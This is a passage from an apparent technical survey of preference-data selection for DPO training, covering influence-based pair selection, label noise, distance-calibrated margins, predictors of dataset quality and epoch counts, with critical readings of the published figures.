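2. Train a copy of the result on the validation pairs.
3. Compute LossDiff and the margin for every training pair.
4. Drop the pairs at the top and bottom of either ranking. On the 8B models the two rules together kept 64% of the pairs, and either rule alone kept 80%.
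5. Retrain on the remaining pairs for two epochs.

On the 5,000 test-bed pairs, LossDiff correlated with exact influence at 0.77 for the Qwen model, and the margin did so at 0.67 for the Llama model. The agreement weakens as training goes on. By the fifth epoch, the margin's correlation for the Llama model had dropped to 0.06, probably because a pair the model has already learned has almost no influence, however large its margin.

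Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the lower-compute selection and the exact one, as the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller set. After one epoch, the combined rule reached 0.78 on the Qwen model and 0.77 on the Llama model, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either score alone. Two random sets that each held 64% of the data would share about 64% of their pairs, so if the sets in this test were that size, 0.78 is only moderately better than chance.

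LossDiff-IRM seems to be about as useful as the exact method it approximates, even though the two choose somewhat different pairs. On Pythia 410M, a model small enough for the exact calculation, training on pairs chosen by exact truncated influence gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 86.2% over the SFT model, compared with 85.2% for pairs chosen by LossDiff-IRM and 73.5% for all pairs.

### What the scores cost

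Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs took 9 hours 58 minutes for the 1B Llama model on one H100 GPU, including nearly four hours for the gradients of the 3,000 validation pairs. The two forward passes of LossDiff-IRM took 4 minutes 59 seconds. The table extends the published timings to 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The second and third rows come from a 2026 study of a single harmful behaviour, covered below.

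| Method | Model | Seconds per pair | Hours for 60,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence, excluding validation gradients | 1B | 4.35 | 72.5 |
| LESS, with compressed gradients | 7B | 1.22 | 20 |
| Probing vector, with internal activations | 7B | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| LossDiff-IRM, forward passes only | 1B | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| LossDiff-IRM, forward passes only | 8B | 0.16 | 2.7 |

(The paper's cost table gives the figure of 4.35 as pairs per second, but its own total times show that it means seconds per pair.)

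Computing exact influence could probably take less than ten hours. A gradient usually takes a few times as long to compute as a forward pass, but here it took about 140 times as long, which suggests a slow implementation. LESS took less than a third of the time per pair on a model seven times larger. Restricting the calculation to a few layers would also save time, but it might miss some of the influence, which Zhang and colleagues found can be spread across all the layers.

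The time for LossDiff-IRM also leaves out most of the computation, because it doesn't count the warm-up epoch or the training of the auxiliary model. The main experiment had 48,908 training pairs. The warm-up, one epoch on 12,227 validation pairs and two final epochs on 64% of the training data process about 124,000 pairs in total, counting repeats, compared with about 98,000 for two epochs on the full training set. The method reduces the data used in the final training, but it saves compute only if the team reuses the selected set for many runs.

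### Win rates on 8B models

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with UltraFeedback. The scores are win rates over each model's own SFT version, with Qwen3 32B as the judge and ties counted as half a win. The paper calls these win rates length-controlled, but the researchers only instructed the judge to ignore length and did not apply AlpacaEval's statistical correction for it.

| Model and training data | UltraFeedback test prompts | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench | Arena-Hard | Average |
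|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full data | 77.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama, random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 | 68.1 | 81.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama, LossDiff-IRM 64% | 84.0 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Qwen, full data | 61.4 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen, random 64% | 61.5 | 64.1 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen, LossDiff-IRM 64% | 67.3 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 68.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report average relative gains over the full data of 11.42% for Llama and 15.14% for Qwen. The Llama gain corresponds to 8.8 points. For Qwen, the win rates in the table give a relative gain of only 11.2%, or 6.9 points. The reported 15.14% is close to the gain on Arena-Hard alone.

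Every run lasted two epochs, so the selected set got 36% fewer updates than the full data but the same number as the random subset. The random subset is therefore the fair comparison. The gaps of 11.5 and 7.0 points are well beyond the sampling error on benchmarks of 500 to 1,000 prompts, though Vicuna-Bench has only 80.

Other runs in the same study make the gains less certain. To check whether holding out validation data hurt the baselines, the researchers trained both models on the validation pairs alone and on the training and validation pairs together. On AlpacaEval, Qwen scored 67.8% with only the 12,227 validation pairs, better than with the full training set, which is four times as large. Fewer updates evidently suited this model, and LossDiff-IRM's lead over this simpler baseline is only 3.7 points. Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 78.4% to 73.2% when the validation pairs were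 added to the training set. A quarter more pairs of the same kind should not lower the score by five points, so scores may vary by several points between runs, and the paper gives only one score per setting.

The thresholds vary by model, and the paper plots the effect of different thresholds on the same four benchmarks that supply the final scores. If the researchers chose the thresholds from those curves, some of the gain comes from picking the best setting after seeing the results.

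Most of the improvement on the 8B models came from LossDiff. Trimming by the margin alone gave AlpacaEval scores of 77.3% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen, no better than training on the full data. Trimming by LossDiff alone gave 84.4% and 68.1%.

A filter based on the score gaps from a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters also came fairly close, with 83.8% for Llama and 69.4% for Qwen. This filter needs no warm-up or validation set, so a team with a stronger reward model has good reason to include it in its comparison. On Qwen, a third approach did better still, at 74.1%. It had the SFT model write eight new responses to each prompt and used the small reward model to build pairs from them. All these scores measure chat answers, so they would not show a loss in mathematics like the one that followed from dropping hard pairs.

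### The validation set

LossDiff-IRM held out 20% of UltraFeedback as a validation set to guide the selection. These pairs had the same distribution of score gaps as the training pairs. The results for Llama and Qwen suggest that training without them did little harm there, but the loss might matter more to a team with 5,000 expensive human labels. Adding 10,000 validation pairs from other datasets brought no consistent gain on the three Pythia models, so a larger validation set is probably not worth collecting.

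Zhang and colleagues also swapped the labels on 10% to 40% of the validation pairs. With 40% swapped, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from the full data. They conclude that the method tolerates noise fairly well.

The rule itself explains part of that tolerance. Swapping every validation label would roughly reverse the LossDiff ranking, but the rule trims both ends equally, so it would keep roughly the same middle. The rule can therefore work even with reversed labels, and its success doesn't show that the validation set reflects what people prefer. It may be removing pairs with unusually large effects of either sign.

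### Tracing one bad behaviour with LESS

Influence estimates can also identify which pairs taught a model a particular bad habit. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its 378,341 DPO pairs. The SFT model refused harmful requests almost every time. After DPO, the model complied with 7.6% of harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit, but still refused most of those without one. In many of the responsible pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer was a refusal.

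One of their methods adapts LESS, a gradient-based technique for selecting supervised fine-tuning data, to the DPO loss. It trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for four epochs on a random 5% of the pairs. It then computes each pair's gradient for only those weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. The method adjusts for the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates, and averages the influence scores over several checkpoints. The validation set is 150 prompts that trigger the bad behaviour, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. Pairs with high influence therefore push the model toward that behaviour, so the team removes the highest-ranked pairs.

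The researchers' own method does not use gradients. It runs the SFT model on the harmful and harmless answers, averages the difference in the model's internal activations into one probing vector, and ranks the pairs by how closely the activation difference between their two responses matches that vector. After each intervention, the researchers retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint and measured how often it complied on 120 prompts, with 100 answers to each.

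| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Probing vector | Judge's toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

LESS did well at smaller removals but lost most of its advantage when the team removed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that this happened because gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs unlike the validation examples. Results for random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about a point mean little, but the rise from 3.1% to 5.8% is larger than that variation. None of the removals clearly changed scores on GSM8K or IFEval.

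Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs lowered the rate more than deleting them did, to 2.5% with LESS and 1.7% with the probing vector. Swapping 30,000 random labels also lowered it, to 5.0%, so only part of the effect comes from finding the right pairs. GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.5% to between 68% and 69% in all of the swapping runs, so deleting the pairs is safer.

The researchers also traced the problem to the models that wrote the responses. Removing every pair involving the four models most over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs cut the rate to 3.3% with the LESS ranking and to 1.2% with a variant of the probing method. They did not remove four random models for comparison.

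Dropping the top of the ranking works here because the validation set contains clean examples of one specific behaviour, and the aim is to unlearn that behaviour. A general validation set like UltraFeedback mixes many preferences with many errors, so a high score is harder to interpret. Ranking all the pairs cost $320 with LESS (128 GPU-hours), $30 with the probing vector (12 GPU-hours), and about $500 in fees with the judge. The GPU costs use the researchers' price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

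### Gradient-aligned pair selection

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, apply a similar derivation to building pairs from a pool of candidate responses for personalized text, such as product reviews in one user's style. They estimate how much a DPO step on a pair would raise the expected score q of the model's answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure the effect on validation loss. To first order, the increase is an inner product between the gradient of that expected score and the DPO update.

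To avoid computing gradients, they assume that the gradients of two responses to the same prompt are nearly orthogonal and equally long. They also assume that the model has stayed close to the one that wrote the candidates. The estimated improvement then becomes proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)\,(q_c-q_r)$$

which is the score gap times the pair's gradient weight. A pair with a gap of 0.3 and a margin of 2 gets 0.119 × 0.3 = 0.036, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of −1 gets 0.731 × 0.1 = 0.073, so the rule prefers the pair that the model ranks wrongly. Before training, every margin is zero, and the rule simply picks the largest score gap.

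The assumption that the gradients have equal norms is doubtful when responses differ in length, because a longer response's gradient sums over more tokens. Jin and colleagues prove that the conclusion still holds when the gradients are moderately correlated.

The test of the rule used Llama 2 7B, with ten candidates per prompt and four writing tasks. On ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with the user's real text, the rule scored between 0.264 and 0.499 across the tasks, against 0.227 to 0.464 for the best competing method on each task. Picking the largest score gap without the gradient weight did almost as well on three of the tasks (both scored 0.448 on abstracts) and clearly worse only on news headlines (0.251 against 0.264).

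The test favoured their method because both the pair selection and the evaluation used ROUGE. Competing methods that chose pairs by the model's own probabilities had no access to ROUGE. The experiment supports a rule for building pairs that takes little compute and is close to best-against-worst selection, but the rule's gradient weight adds little.

### Reusing a selected set on another model

Zhang and colleagues argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model can harm another. Part of their evidence is that the sets selected for two Pythia models overlap more than the sets selected for models from different families. Fixed filters, which choose the same pairs for every model, also gave uneven results. Filtering by GPT-4's score gaps raised Llama's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. However,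 Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, and the same filter left Qwen's score on AlpacaEval unchanged.

Neither finding comes from a direct test, which would train one model on the set selected for another. Partial overlap between the sets also doesn't show that doing this would cause harm. Two models' selections could differ on thousands of pairs near the thresholds, where keeping or dropping a pair makes little difference, and still match on the mislabeled pairs at the extremes.

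The margin studies suggest that selections can be reused more widely across models, because Gao and colleagues' difficulty ranking held across four models and the pairs that Deng and colleagues chose with a 3B model also helped an 8B one. But those studies measured difficulty, which may transfer better than influence because influence also depends on what the model still has to learn at a particular checkpoint.

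A team that moves to a new model can therefore probably keep earlier deletions of wrong labels, but should treat the trimmed middle set as specific to the model that produced it. Before rescoring, it can train the new model on the old selected set and on a random set of the same size. If the old set beats the random set by about as much as it did on the original model, rescoring is unlikely to add much. If it doesn't, the team can make a new selection, which at 8B takes the warm-up epoch, the auxiliary model and two or three hours of forward passes.

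## Judging a dataset before training on it

The surest way to compare datasets is to run DPO on each and score the results, but this takes a lot of compute when there are several candidates and each needs a learning-rate sweep. Researchers have therefore looked for metrics that predict downstream performance before training. The best published ones correlate with results at about 0.6 to 0.8, each across only about a dozen trained models. Results from training a different starting model on the same datasets seem to predict their ranking about as well.

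### Three measures tested on reward models

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposed judging a preference dataset by its scale, its tolerance of wrong labels and the information in its pairs. They trained reward models, not DPO models, on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

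Researchers tested the effect of dataset size by training on growing fractions of each dataset. Accuracy rose most with each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF (2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model), and models needed at least half its pairs to reach 95% of their final accuracy. With HH-RLHF, they needed only 10% to 25% of the pairs, so most were redundant for this purpose. Adding more pairs often did not improve results on RewardBench.

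Noise tolerance was measured by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and retraining. The table gives the percentage of the original held-out accuracy that remained when the responses were swapped in 30% of pairs.

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
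| Chatbot Arena | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, but the percentages of accuracy retained make them look more so than they are, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's original accuracy was 70%, guessing would retain 71% of it. On that assumption, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF fell from 70% to about 55%, which is a loss of three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

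The proposed explanation for why accuracy tolerates flipped labels is that they push the predicted probabilities toward 50% but move few across it. Accuracy counts only which side of 50% a prediction falls on.

One study measured information content by embedding both responses in each pair and computing their cosine similarity, and it treated pairs below 0.8 as highly informative. Training on those pairs often worked better than training on a random sample of the same size for a 350-million-parameter model, but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

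### What flipped labels do to DPO

A DPO-trained model is more sensitive to label noise than a reward model, because the size of the margin determines how far the model moves. Deng and colleagues argued that flipped labels shrink the best-fitting margin. Flipping 30% of the labels, for example, cuts a margin of 2 to 0.63. A reward model would still rank the responses correctly, but DPO would aim for less than a third of the original shift.

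In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how incorrect preference labels affect DPO. They started from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to define the correct labels and to judge the results. They then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels in three ways, for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogues, running 5 to 10 seeds per setting.

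Up to a noise level of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate over the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The kind of noise made no significant difference, and neither a larger β nor more dropout reduced the damage from noise.

In other DPO experiments, flipping more labels also worsened results, but the size of the drop varied. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% on a planning task lowered DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L only from 83.0% to 79.6%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of labels lowered preference accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2%, which removes about 60% of the advantage over guessing at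 50%.

*CompassDPO* (2026) describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to label flips of up to 30% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found that performance fell on UltraFeedback for every method it tried. Both papers introduce noise-resistant losses, which is an incentive to choose conditions that hurt plain DPO. The loss in the public-health paper did slightly worse than the baseline when noise was low.

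Shen and colleagues want new datasets to come with a measurement of their noise tolerance, on the view that better datasets tolerate more. As a forecast of quality, this has a weakness. If a share ε of the labels is already wrong and a team flips a random share δ, the new error rate is

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon+\delta(1-2\varepsilon)$$

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate of a clean dataset from 5% to 14%, but that of a very noisy one only from 40% to 42%. If win rate falls with label error at the rates Gao, Alon and Metzler measured, the clean set would lose up to 9 points of win rate and the noisy one 4 to 6. A noisy dataset can therefore look more tolerant of flipped labels than a clean one. Reading 100 pairs is a better test of label quality than flipping labels.

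### Distance-calibrated reward margin

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, worked on DPO itself and reached almost the opposite view of similarity. They argue that every difference between two responses teaches the model something, including differences in tone or formatting that nobody wanted to teach. A good pair should differ a lot in quality and little in everything else. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

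$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_c-r_r)-\tfrac12}{e+p+1}$$

Here r_c and r_r are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The edit distance e is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

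In a hypothetical pair A, the chosen response is the rejected one with a single wrong step corrected. In a hypothetical pair B, two different models answered from scratch, and the chosen response is better than the rejected one by twice the margin in pair A.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| σ(gap) − ½ | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| Edit distance | 30 | 400 |
| Log-probability difference | 9 | 99 |
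| Denominator | 40 | 500 |
| DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | 18.7 | 3.0 |

Pair A scores six times as high despite the smaller reward gap.

The reward gaps are small because Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM, whose average gaps in their datasets were between 0.01 and 0.04. At that scale, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line. If a reward model's scores were spread a hundred times as widely, gaps of 0.03 and 0.06 would become 3 and 6, and the numerators would be 0.453 and 0.498. Doubling the gap would then barely change the numerator, and DCRM would mostly measure distance. A team that switches reward models should rescale the scores first. Long answers also tend to have large edit distances, so DCRM will rank a code dataset below a chat dataset for reasons unrelated to quality.

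### Three types of dataset

Huang and Goyal built several datasets from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one type, a single model writes both responses and a reward model picks the winner. In another, two models write one response each and a reward model picks the winner. The last type uses the same two models, but the stronger model's response always wins. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat after two epochs of DPO at β = 0.1.

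| Writers and labels | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | – | 12.6 |
| The model in training | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 427 | 74 | 1.82 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, reward model picks | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.1 |
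| Gemma 2 9B always over Llama 3 8B | 490 | 212 | 2.08 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B always over Mistral 7B | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.3 |

The sets with two writers and fixed labels did worst. Huang and Goyal traced part of the damage to emojis and bold text, which the stronger writer used more and the trained models then overused. The same problem later appeared in two-writer data from a single model family. Fixed labels also lowered Llama 2's GSM8K accuracy from 23.3% to between 18.6% and 19.8%.

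The paper's claim that fixed labels leave a model worse than it started is less well supported. After training on the Gemma and Mistral pairs, Llama 2's raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, but its length-controlled score rose slightly. Llama 3.2 1B scored 14.2% before training. Its score after training on the same pairs is 10.3% in the main table and 17.8% in the appendix, so the two figures support opposite conclusions.

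Across 13 ways of building the data, the average DCRM correlated with the gain at 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. Its parts correlated nearly as strongly with the gain on AlpacaEval: −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward gap. If the 13 points were independent, the 95% interval around 0.59 would run from about 0.06 to 0.86, which is too wide to show that the combined score is better than its parts.

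Across the 10 or 11 datasets that the appendix lists for each starting model, DCRM's correlation with the final scores is 0.85 for Llama 2 7B Chat, 0.63 for Gemma 2B and 0.43 for Llama 3.2 1B (0.52 if the main table's conflicting figure is the right one). For Llama 2, the correlation falls to 0.49 without the two datasets whose responses the model wrote itself. Much of what DCRM predicts is therefore that a model learns well from its own responses, which a team would know without computing DCRM.

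### Pairing responses by DCRM

DCRM is more useful for choosing pairs within a pool. The usual rule pairs the best-scoring response with the worst. Best-of-N² pairing instead computes DCRM for every possible pair among N responses and keeps the pair with the highest value. Each table cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate with the usual rule and then with best-of-N², for five responses per model.

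| Writers of the responses | Llama 2 7B Chat (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Gemma 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 22.4 / 22.4 | 22.8 / 24.8 | 27.0 / 28.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 / 17.4 | 19.4 / 21.7 | 23.0 / 26.7 |
| Two different models | 16.2 / 16.8 | 21.7 / 24.5 | 24.4 / 26.1 |

Best-of-N² pairing never did worse in the nine comparisons, and it raised the win rate by 1.8 points on average. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so most of the comparisons are weak evidence on their own, and they aren't independent because they all use the same test prompts. The gain is about as large as the gain from choosing prompts by preference variance, and the method takes little extra work because the responses and reward scores already exist.

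Llama 2 reached only 14.8% when the closest pair was chosen without regard to reward, so similarity helps only if the two responses still differ in quality. Dropping either distance term made little difference, so a team with existing ratings can compute edit distance alone and skip the forward passes through the reference model.

### Other predictors

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a labeller's accuracy predicts the result of DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all of them. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine models, so only the labeller differed.

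Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in comparisons of the nine trained models and three unmodified ones. The trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, against 1178 for the starting model. At those scores, the best trained model would beat the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored no higher than the starting model.

The labeller's accuracy on a separate set of human votes was the best single predictor. The evaluations as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77, but with nine models, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 49 combinations of metric and prompt category on the human votes alone. Among 49 predictors unrelated to each other or to the outcome, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.7 by chance. The metrics are related to each other, so the bias is smaller, but 0.77 is probably too high.

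Two further tests support the earlier finding that a reward model's general benchmark score is a poor guide to training results. Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with DPO results among their top reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the two sets of scores correlate at −0.2.

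A reward model's agreement with a dataset's existing labels also does not predict how whole datasets will rank. Of the five datasets Djuhera and colleagues compared, their reward model agreed most often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, yet that dataset ranked last on the Llama model and fourth on the Qwen model. Deleting misordered pairs improved every dataset, so the signal is still useful for filtering pairs within a dataset.

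The last row of the table uses a real training run on a different model as the predictor. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, the five datasets' gains on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B correlate at 0.87. In Huang and Goyal's tables, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B were both trained on the same seven datasets, and their final scores correlate at about 0.8.

| Predictor | What varied | Trained models | Result | Another starting model |
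|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRM (Huang and Goyal) | Writers, labels, pairing | 13 settings | Correlation 0.59 | Positive on all three, 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Labeller's accuracy on human votes (Frick and colleagues) | Labeller only | 9 | Correlation 0.77 | Only one used |
| Reward model's benchmark score (*RewardBench 2*) | Reward model | 8, with PPO | Correlation −0.2 | No DPO runs |
| Reward model's agreement with labels (Djuhera and colleagues) | Whole datasets | 10 | Set with highest agreement ranked last and fourth | Failed on both |
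| Average chosen score (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*) | Chosen response, same rejected one | 4 sets, three seeds | Win rate rose at every tier | Only one used |
| Score gap (Geng and colleagues) | Pair of writers | 21 | Helped up to a threshold, then flat | Best pair also worked on a second model |
| Length difference (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*) | Pair of writers | 20 | A pair with almost no difference gained 0.95 points, against a mean of 0.4 | Same pair hurt a fifth model |
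| More pairs on the same prompts (Lambert and colleagues) | Pairs per prompt | 3 | No gain | Only one used |
| Score after training another starting model | Whole datasets | 10 and 14 | Correlations 0.87 and about 0.8 | This is the test itself |

Five and seven datasets are too few to show that a pilot run predicts results better than computed metrics do. Still, the value of a single pair may depend on the model, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue, while large differences between whole datasets mostly hold across models.

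### When datasets differ in several ways at once

Most of these correlations come from datasets that differ in several properties at once. For example, Huang and Goyal's single-writer sets used the best and worst of five responses, while their two-writer sets had only one response from each model. When they generated five responses per model for the two-writer sets and picked the pair with the widest reward gap, Llama 2's score rose from 14.1% to 16.2%. Part of the apparent effect of the writers therefore came from the number of candidates.

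Confounding can also change a predictor's correlation with the result when DPO itself works the same way. In the tiered experiment of *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, each extra unit of reward added about 2.7 points on the chosen side and 0.5 on the rejected side. Even if this held exactly, confounding could change the correlation for a researcher who measured only the gap between the two rewards, across many datasets in which both had a standard deviation of 1.

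If the two scores vary independently, the gap correlates with the win rate at 0.82. If better writers tend to supply both responses, so that the two scores correlate at 0.9, the gap's correlation with the win rate falls to 0.32. Researchers could therefore judge the score gap an excellent or a poor predictor, depending on how strongly the two scores correlate in their data.

Across the seven tiered sets, the score gap between the two responses in a pair correlates with the win rate at only 0.27, although widening the gap raised the win rate every time the researchers held one response fixed.

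### A pilot that separates the properties

A team can avoid this by building small datasets in which the properties vary independently. This requires a pool with many rated responses per prompt, such as responses from 30 models. The design below varies the chosen response's rating (out of 5), the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, how much longer the chosen response is, and the number of unique prompts. Every set has 10,000 pairs, so a set with 2,500 prompts has four pairs per prompt. The win rates are invented, and each represents an average over two seeds.

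| Set | Chosen rating | Score gap | Chosen longer by | Unique prompts | Win rate over SFT model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0% | 2,500 | 52 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 10,000 | 59 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0% | 10,000 | 54 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 2,500 | 60 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 10,000 | 51 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2,500 | 57 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 50% | 2,500 | 53 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 10,000 | 62 |

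The four sets with a high chosen rating (2, 4, 6 and 8) contain each level of every other property twice, and so do the four sets with a low rating. The difference between the two groups' averages, 59.5 − 52.5 = 7 points, is therefore the effect of the rating. The same subtraction gives 2.5 points for a wider gap, 1 point for more prompts and −0.5 points for a longer chosen response.

If a single run has an error of about 2.1 points, from the choice of 805 test prompts and from the seed, each effect has a standard error of 2 × 2.1/√16, or about 1.05 points. Only the effects of the rating and the gap are distinguishable from zero. Testing the properties one at a time with the same 16 runs would give less precise estimates, because each run would be used in only one comparison.

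Eight sets cover half of the 16 possible combinations, so they can show that two properties reinforce each other but not which two. For example, a joint effect of rating and gap looks the same as one of length and prompts. A team that finds a large joint effect can run the other eight sets to find out which pair causes it.

The pilot works best under a few conditions:

- Use only prompts whose responses can fill all eight sets, and draw the 2,500 prompts at random from the 10,000. Otherwise, the prompts will differ between sets along with the properties.
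- Tune the learning rate on an equal mixture of the eight sets, then hold it and the number of updates fixed. Three epochs at a batch size of 32 take about 940 updates. At the speed of the Tülu 3 run, the 16 runs would take about 140 GPU-hours on an 8B model.
- Score mathematics and instruction following as well as chat, because the effects may differ between them.
- Repeat the design on a second starting model if the dataset will serve several.

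The team can also compute DCRM or any other candidate predictor on the eight sets and compare the values with the win rates. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero.

A team that is only choosing among finished datasets doesn't need this design. It can train on 10,000 random pairs from each, with the same number of updates and two seeds, and compare the scores. This pilot should use the target model or one about as strong, because the Tülu 3 results at 8B and 70B suggest that a pilot on a small model could understate the benefit of a dataset whose main advantage is that stronger models wrote its responses.

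## Setting the number of passes over the data

In DPO experiments on datasets of similar size, the best stopping point has ranged from a quarter of an epoch to three epochs. Much of this variation comes from differences in how far each epoch moved the model from its reference and in what the researchers tested afterwards.

### What happens when the model sees a pair again

A small gradient step on a pair always raises that pair's own margin. To first order, the rise is

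$$\Delta m=\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$$

where η is the learning rate, and g_c and g_r are the two response gradients from the influence formula. The step's effect on any other pair depends on how well the two pairs' gradients line up, so it is usually smaller and can be negative. With repeated passes, margins on the training pairs therefore grow faster than margins on unseen pairs.

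Suppose training on the rest of the dataset has given a correctly labelled pair a margin of 1 and a pair with swapped labels a margin of −1. If ηβ²‖g_c − g_r‖² is 1 for both, further visits change the margins as follows.

| Further visits | Correct pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.72 |

After two passes over the data, the model's preference on the swapped pair matches the wrong label and has shifted more than twice as far as its preference on the correctly labeled pair.

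Training accuracy, the share of training pairs with a positive margin, typically jumps at the start of the second epoch. Training software usually computes it on each batch just before updating on that batch, so during the first epoch the pairs are new to the model and the curve is in effect a held-out score. By the second epoch, the model has already trained on every pair. The jump shows that the model remembers the pairs and is not evidence that its answers have improved.

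The probabilities of both responses can fall as well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that this should happen when the reference model has already trained on the chosen responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so

$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

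If the chosen responses are roughly samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference, because a KL divergence can't be negative. In experiments, win rates rose as the log-ratio fell and declined only after it had fallen some distance, so a falling chosen probability alone is a poor reason to stop training. The approximation is weaker for datasets like UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the chosen responses.

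When training lowers the total probability of the responses in the dataset, responses outside it must become more likely. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible responses for 500 epochs. The probability of the chosen responses rose early and then fell, while the two responses that appeared in no pair gained the lost probability. Yan and colleagues designed the example to exaggerate the effect, and note that real DPO uses each pair only a few times.

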